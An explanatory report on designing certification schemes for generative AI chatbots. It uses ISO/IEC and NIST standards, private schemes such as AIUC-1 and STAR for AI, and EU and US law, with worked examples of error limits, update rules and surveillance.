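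*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar companies that hadn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Certification was therefore more clearly associated with commercial success than with safety. Better management may explain part of the commercial result, since better managers could have been more likely to adopt the standard.

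The evidence on environmental standards is more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for earlier emissions and compliance. ISO 14001 doesn't set emission limits, just as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set error rates, so a process standard can apparently improve results. But these facilities were also subject to inspections and legal limits, and most chatbot providers are not.

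The strongest design comes from an experiment on auditors at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

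The experiment didn't involve management system certificates, and ISO/IEC 42006 has rules on impartiality that Gujarat's old system may have lacked. But AI providers also choose and pay their certification bodies, and the auditors rely mostly on the provider's own test results. Repeating a few measurements would be a cheap way to check those results. For example, a second team could put 100 of company A's recorded test questions to the same version of the chatbot, mark the answers without seeing the original marks, and compare the two error rates.

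## Designing an assessment scheme that fits the standards and the law

An assessment scheme is a set of rules that specifies what assessors examine, the requirements it has to meet and how to check them. The scheme owner, which writes and maintains the rules, can be a regulator, a trade association, a certification body or a large buyer. No ISO/IEC or NIST document is a complete scheme for assessing a generative AI provider, so the owner has to combine several and make the remaining decisions.

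A scheme can be part of an ordinary contract rather than a formal programme with a logo. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to schemes, explains that a scheme exists whenever anyone carries out a conformity assessment, and gives a purchase agreement as an example (ISO/IEC, 2025). An insurer has therefore written a small scheme if its contract with company B limits unsupported claims to 2% of answers and states who marks them.

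### The two guides for scheme owners

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17067, from 2013, covers only the certification of products, processes and services. The second edition extends the guidance to every kind of assessment. It reached the final draft stage on 18 May 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), and the European catalogue entry gives March 2027 as the publication date (ISO/IEC, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42007 will supplement it for AI systems. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027. ISO/IEC (2024) proposed the project because auditors were already certifying organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, but there was no international guidance on certifying an AI system itself.

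The August 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 is for sale, and its public consultation closed in November. The June 2024 draft is free, but several of its clauses contain only notes, so a scheme owner should check anything taken from it against the 2026 draft. Both guides only give advice, so nobody can certify a scheme against them.

### The scheme owner's decisions

The scheme owner should first check that no suitable scheme already exists. ISO/IEC 42007 seeks to discourage overlapping certificates, which cost providers money and confuse buyers. ISO/IEC advises that the owner should be a legal entity with insurance or reserves, and should use people who understand both the technology and conformity assessment.

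The table lists the main decisions in order. Everything in the last column comes only from the 2024 draft.

| Decision | Draft of ISO/IEC 17067 | Only in the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State results, with limits and tolerances | Include the laws that apply where people use the system |
| Depth of assessment | Balance consistent results against flexibility | Set levels of depth according to risk |
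| Activities | State who does what, when, where, how and how often | Choose from testing, auditing, inspection and other methods |
| Earlier results | State whether and when assessors can use them | State whether the provider's own results count |
| Statement of conformity | Identify the object clearly and control how the holder uses the statement | Name the intended users and uses, and any excluded uses |
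| Surveillance | Consider how likely and how serious a failure would be | Notes on periodic and continuous checks, but no advice yet |

A usable requirement for company A would be "no more than 2% of answers to 1,000 new questions about uploaded documents contain an unsupported claim, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is no higher than 3%". In February, ISO/IEC (2026) approved a new edition of ISO/IEC 17007, which gives guidance on writing requirements that people can assess. The 2024 draft cites the 2009 edition.

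None of these guides sets the 2% limit. The scheme owner has to settle it with the people who will depend on the result. If only providers take part, they may choose a limit they all already meet, and the certificate won't help buyers tell them apart.

**Depth.** The 2024 draft suggests varying the depth of assessment with the risk, but doesn't define any levels. An owner could define three:

| Level | What the assessor does | Example at company A |
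|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads A's test plan and results | Refusals of harmless questions |
| 2 | Also repeats a sample of A's tests | Unsupported claims about documents |
| 3 | Designs and runs separate tests | Dangerous medical answers, and help with weapons |

According to ISO/IEC, the owner can consider whether the provider has a conforming management system when setting these levels. Given an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an assessor could reasonably skip rechecking who approves A's releases. But the certificate would be a poor reason to move medical answers from level 3 to level 2, because it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

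**Activities.** The scheme owner decides which methods to use and who can carry them out, including whether assessors must be accredited to the relevant competence standard. Accreditation rules should refer to the arrangement now run by Global ACI (2026), which succeeded the bodies named in the 2024 draft.

The scheme also needs a rule for automated grading. ISO/IEC advises that when an AI tool carries out an assessment by itself, the people who created it or are responsible for its use are indirectly doing the assessment. If a model marks all 1,000 of A's answers, the scheme should therefore name the person or firm responsible for any marking mistakes.

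Reusing a provider's existing test reports saves money, but the owner should require every result for the version under assessment, including the failures. Suppose provider A's true rate of unsupported claims is 2.5%. A single test of 1,000 questions has about an 18% chance of finding a rate of 2% or less. If A pays five laboratories to run separate tests of that size, the chance that at least one finds 2% or less is about 63%, and A could submit only that report.

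The scheme also has to state when a result is too old, or the system tested too different, for the result to be reused. B could reuse A's results from tests for hidden faults in the model's training data if the model version is the same. It couldn't reuse A's results from tests of medical answers, because B has added its own instructions and filters.

**Statement of conformity.** A test result applies only to the items tested, but a certificate can cover the whole object. Certifying a chatbot version can mean drawing a conclusion about every answer it will give from 1,000 tested answers, so the scheme needs a separate review and decision after the tests.

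The 2024 draft lists the possible contents of a certificate, including the system's unique identification, its intended uses, the requirements with their dates, and the date of the next assessment. The list doesn't include measured results, but a buyer of generative AI needs them. A's certificate could read:

> Company A's chatbot, version 3.3, is for office writing and research in English and Spanish, not for medical or legal advice. Of 1,000 answers about uploaded documents, 1.6% contained unsupported claims (the limit is 2%). Full results are available from the certification body.

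An enforceable agreement should control how A uses the certificate. The owner also needs to decide what A must do if the chatbot later fails, such as removing the mark from its website and telling customers.

**Surveillance.** The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 describes several types of product certification scheme, which differ mainly in what happens after the first certificate. Types 1a to 5 are for products, and type 6 is for services and processes. The draft doesn't apply any of them to chatbots, so the last column is an interpretation.

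| Type | Checks after certification | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | Test version 3.3 once; the certificate doesn't cover later versions |
| 2 | Samples from the market | Question the public chatbot through an ordinary account |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and checks on production | Test the next version before release, and examine the release process |
| 5 | Samples from either place, with checks on production, management system audits or both | Combine live tests with audits of A |
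| 6 | Management system audits, and checks on the service or process | Audit A and assess the service it provides |

Testing through an ordinary account is especially useful for AI because the provider can't give the assessor a more cautious version than customers get. But it finds faults only after they have reached the public, so tests before release are still necessary for severe harms. ISO/IEC advises choosing surveillance that counteracts incentives to break the rules without adding unnecessary costs, and unannounced tests do this fairly cheaply.

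The owner can also check the assessors by repeating some of their work and keeping the choice of cases secret. In the experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, a set of changes that included repeat measurements made auditors' reports more honest.

### The disagreement over joint certification

The 2024 draft uses the term "joint certification" for a scheme that certifies an AI system as a product and also certifies an organisation's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters recorded four reactions to it.

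Supporters thought this was the strongest basis for trust, but others preferred to focus on the AI system because companies set their own objectives under a management system standard.

A third group objected mainly to the name, because many product certification schemes already assess the manufacturer's management system and a new label could confuse buyers without changing anything. The drafters replied that in ordinary type 5 and type 6 schemes the assessor may simply rely on the management system certificate, while in a joint certification the assessor would look much more closely at the management controls that affect the product.

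Suppose A again raises its chatbot's upload limit without testing the change. An assessor who only files A's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate won't notice. The management system auditor, who checks a sample of A's changes, might also miss it. An assessor who compares version 3.3 with version 3.2 and asks to see the test for each change would probably find it.

The last group objected that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given the EU's own requirements, and that joint certification made the framework less flexible. The drafters replied that the guide also has to serve countries with no AI regulation, where the first schemes are likely to be voluntary.

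There is a strong case for assessing both when a product changes as often as a chatbot. Tests show how version 3.3 behaves, and an audit gives some reason to expect that A will test version 3.4 properly. The objection that companies set their own objectives is also much weaker if the scheme sets the error limits itself. The objection about flexibility has merit, but a scheme could meet it by accepting another management system standard where the law calls for one. The owner should also decide what happens if one certificate lapses. If the management system certificate lapses, it would be sensible to suspend the product certificate too, since its validity after an update depends on A's processes.

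### When an update calls for reassessment

A chatbot's certificate can become outdated quickly because the provider may change the model, filters or instructions several times a month. A kettle's certificate remains useful because the factory keeps making the same kettle. The 2024 draft's clause on updates contains only a note that begins "Not sure how to tackle this."

The note raises two possibilities. Reassessment could depend on the size of the change, with small patches allowed and larger changes requiring a new assessment. Or the certificate could remain valid until the system gets worse in some property, such as robustness or security. A rule based on size is easy to apply but misses small changes with large effects. A rule based on performance covers those, but somebody has to test the system after each change.

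Under the draft of ISO/IEC 17067, the scheme owner decides, and should state, how much a provider can change before a new assessment is necessary. The EU AI Act partly answers this question for high-risk systems by requiring a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A scheme could borrow this idea by having the provider list its expected changes in advance.

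A workable rule for A's chatbot might combine size and performance:

| Change | What company A does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new ability such as acting in other software | Applies for a new assessment | Doesn't cover the new version until the certification body decides |
| New filter, standing instructions or input limit | Repeats the affected tests before release and sends the results to the assessor | Continues if every result is within its limit |
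| Urgent repair of a dangerous fault | Releases the repair at once and repeats the tests within five working days | Continues unless a test fails |
| New layout or colours | Records the change | Continues |

Without the rule on urgent repairs, a provider might leave a dangerous fault in place to keep its certificate. It might also label a major change as minor, so the assessor should sample entries from the change log and check how the provider classified them.

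Each test should compare the new version with the scheme's limit rather than with the previous version. Suppose the scheme allowed each update to raise the rate of unsupported claims by up to 0.2 percentage points. Twelve updates that each added 0.1 points would all pass, but the rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.6%, above the 2% limit.

A can change the model that B's service runs on, so the scheme should also treat a change by a supplier the same way as a change by the certificate holder. If A doesn't tell B about its updates, B can't keep the certificate.

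### What a mapping between standards hides

A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that matches the provisions of one document with those of another. Dhiman argues that common mappings of ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act conceal differences in the documents' legal status, what they govern and how they treat risk.

A typical row might match control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, on verification and validation, with NIST's MEASURE 2.5 and Article 15 of the Act. All three concern whether an AI system works properly. The next table expands that row.

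| | ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 | NIST, MEASURE 2.5 | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it calls for | Documented test measures and criteria for using them | A demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, with its limits recorded | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| What it governs | The organisation's process | The risk management of an AI system | The high-risk AI system |
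| Status | Required if the company adopts the control for its certificate | Voluntary | Law |
| Why it applies | The company's risk assessment calls for it | The organisation chooses it | The system falls into a high-risk category |

The weak version of company A, which asks 50 questions and accepts serious errors in 15% of answers, could satisfy A.6.2.4 because it has a documented procedure and criteria. It would struggle to show that the chatbot is valid and reliable, as MEASURE 2.5 suggests. A small company that hires an excellent laboratory for a single test but never writes a procedure could do well under MEASURE 2.5 and have a nonconformity under A.6.2.4. In both cases, a simple mapping would count a tick for one provision as a tick for the other.

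A good test record could still support all three provisions, as long as someone judges it separately against each one. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and evidence that keeps the three risk judgements separate, but has not yet tested the approach in field studies. A scheme owner who publishes a mapping should at least add a column for what each provision needs beyond the shared evidence. The column would list the written procedure for A.6.2.4 and the conditions under which the results may not hold for MEASURE 2.5.

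### AIUC-1 and STAR for AI

Two private schemes already combine material from ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in July 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI that October as an extension of its public registry of cloud providers. The table describes the main features of each.

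| | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI agents and the company's controls over them | The organisation and its AI services |
| Requirements | Controls for security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society | The Alliance's matrix of 243 AI controls; ISO/IEC 42001 as well at level 2 |
| Assessor | An independent auditor, with technical tests of the agent | The provider at level 1; a certification body for the ISO/IEC 42001 part of level 2 |
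| After the first assessment | Technical tests at least quarterly, and a new certificate each year | Updated self-assessments, and the usual ISO/IEC 42001 audits at level 2 |
| Main use | Evidence about an agent's behaviour | Comparing many suppliers' controls |

AIUC-1 and STAR for AI differ most in testing. AIUC-1 includes attempts to make the agent fail, while STAR for AI relies mostly on questionnaire answers and the management system certificate. At launch, level 2 of STAR for AI also required an automated tool to score the questionnaire. Such a tool can find vague or missing answers, but it can't detect when a convincing answer describes a control the provider doesn't have.

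STAR for AI is cheap at Level 1, and its public registry lets a buyer compare suppliers before contacting them. An insurer choosing among 30 chatbot suppliers could use the registry to cut the list to five, then ask those five for test results. If the insurer planned to let B's service approve claims without a human, quarterly tests like those in AIUC-1 would be much more useful than another questionnaire.

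Both owners also have interests that a buyer should consider. An insurer pays when an agent causes a loss, which gives AIUC a reason to make its tests demanding. But AIUC also earns more when more companies buy certificates and policies. The Cloud Security Alliance's members include cloud providers that would have to meet any stricter requirements.

Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or public procurement. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. AIUC, the lead author's employer, would benefit from such recognition, but the precedent is still a good one, though electrical faults are easier to reproduce than a chatbot's bad answers. The report also recommends accrediting the auditors, and a government should probably require accreditation before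 it relies on any private scheme.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its high-risk system or general-purpose model meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only after the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

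ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Act requires a quality management system designed to make high-risk AI systems comply with the law, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation pursue its own objectives. A certificate can help a provider organise its evidence, but an authority can still ask for proof that the provider meets every legal requirement.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for this purpose. The closest to ISO/IEC 42001 is prEN 18286, a quality management standard that went out for public comment in October 2025. Others cover risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. "prEN" marks a draft, so a provider should check the Official Journal before relying on the presumption of conformity.

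The same committee is separately adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, which could easily mislead buyers because the "EN" prefix won't create a presumption of conformity. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* is planned for publication in January 2028, and the comment period for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) ended on 10 October. The European bodies have also published a technical report on AI conformity assessment. According to iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, the report covers the use of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, and identifies gaps in existing schemes.

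The EU changed several deadlines in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Combined with the Act's original dates, Dhiman's account gives this timetable:

- Rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.
- New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.
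- Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, apply from 2 December 2027.
- Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

B's service answers questions about travel policies, which doesn't make it high-risk. If it also assessed risks and set prices for people's health insurance, it would fall into a high-risk category, and the December 2027 deadline would apply. The Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, so a voluntary scheme with an independent assessor could require more than the law does.

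A's model comes under the rules for general-purpose models. Until there is a harmonised standard, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

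Following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, but the code requires more specific evidence than ISO/IEC 42001 does, including a report to the EU's AI Office on each model with systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models generally have to update that report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. Developers still decide how much risk to accept, so the code doesn't supply the limits missing from the ISO/IEC standards either.

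### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

Some US state laws have rewarded companies for following standards. Under Colorado's original AI law, a company had a legal defence if it found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so the old defence is no longer a reason to get certified.

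A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 contains a similar defence. It forbids certain deliberate uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing. Discovering one through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

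"Substantially complies" is hard to define when the profile contains 212 optional actions. A company could adopt 180 of them and still skip the few that mattered. The best way to prepare would be to keep a dated record of which actions the company adopted and which it omitted. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help a company argue that it followed another recognised framework, but a court would still have to decide whether it complied.

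California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, uses standards to increase transparency. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. This requirement applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

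SB 53 doesn't require a certificate. A developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework and still leave readers unsure what the developer does differently as a result. An assessment scheme could help by requiring the developer to name each standard, list the parts it uses and cite the evidence that it follows them.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government stop dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

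Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

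If one of these bills passes, a private scheme could use results from earlier government evaluations, provided the assessor can see the methods and the version tested. A private certificate couldn't replace the approval that the MONITOR Act would require unless the law or regulator allowed it. A scheme owner should put references to laws in a dated annex that it can revise without rewriting the rest of the scheme. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 advises owners to monitor the documents they rely on and give participants time to adapt to changes.

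### A one-page scheme for a generative AI provider

The scheme in this example certifies A's chatbot and requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for A's management system. "17067" refers to the 2025 draft and "42007" to the 2024 draft. The last column marks what the scheme owner has to decide because no ISO/IEC or NIST standard supplies it.

| Element | Rule | Source | Not supplied by any standard |
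|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A legal entity run by insurers, providers and patients' groups | 17067 | The balance of votes |
| Objects | The management system, and a named version of the chatbot | 17067; 42007 | An agreed format for describing the chatbot |
| Organisation | A holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers training, testing and release | ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | The minimum scope |
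| Risks | A considers NIST's twelve risks, and harmful actions that nobody requested | NIST AI 600-1 | The added risk |
| Limits | Unsupported claims in no more than 2% of 1,000 answers; no more than 8 dangerous errors in 5,000 health answers; no serious red-team finding left unresolved | 17067, which recommends limits | All the figures, and the meaning of "serious" |
| Tests | New questions, customer settings, and a protocol fixed before the first run | ISO/IEC TS 25058; NIST AI 800-2 draft | The number of questions |
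| Depth | Independent tests for medical and weapons risks; repeated samples for other errors | 42007 | The levels and which risks belong in each |
| Assessors | An accredited laboratory, product certification body and management system auditor, with a language model specialist | ISO/IEC 17025, 17065 and 42006 | The specialist's qualifications |
| Earlier results | All results for the same version from the past six months | 17067; 42007 | The six months |
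| Certificate | Version, uses, exclusions, measured results and an expiry date one year after issue | 42007 | The duty to publish results, and the one-year period |
| Updates | A new model or ability needs a new assessment; other changes that can affect answers need repeat tests | 17067, which calls for a rule | The rule itself |
| Surveillance | Unannounced tests of the public chatbot every quarter, and a yearly audit | 17067; ISO/IEC 17021-1 for the audit | The quarterly interval |
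| Failure | A tells customers within two working days, and loses the certificate if it doesn't correct the fault within 20 | 17067, which calls for a procedure | Both deadlines |
| Law | A dated annex lists the laws covered and states that the certificate doesn't prove compliance | 42007 for the list | The choice of countries |

The limits need a trial before anyone writes them into a contract. The owner could test three or four chatbots and publish the results without the providers' names. If every chatbot passes easily, the limits are probably too loose to help buyers. If every chatbot fails the limit for dangerous health answers, the owner shouldn't raise it just so that some can be certified. The owner could exclude health questions from the certificate, but only for chatbots that reliably redirect people who ask such questions.
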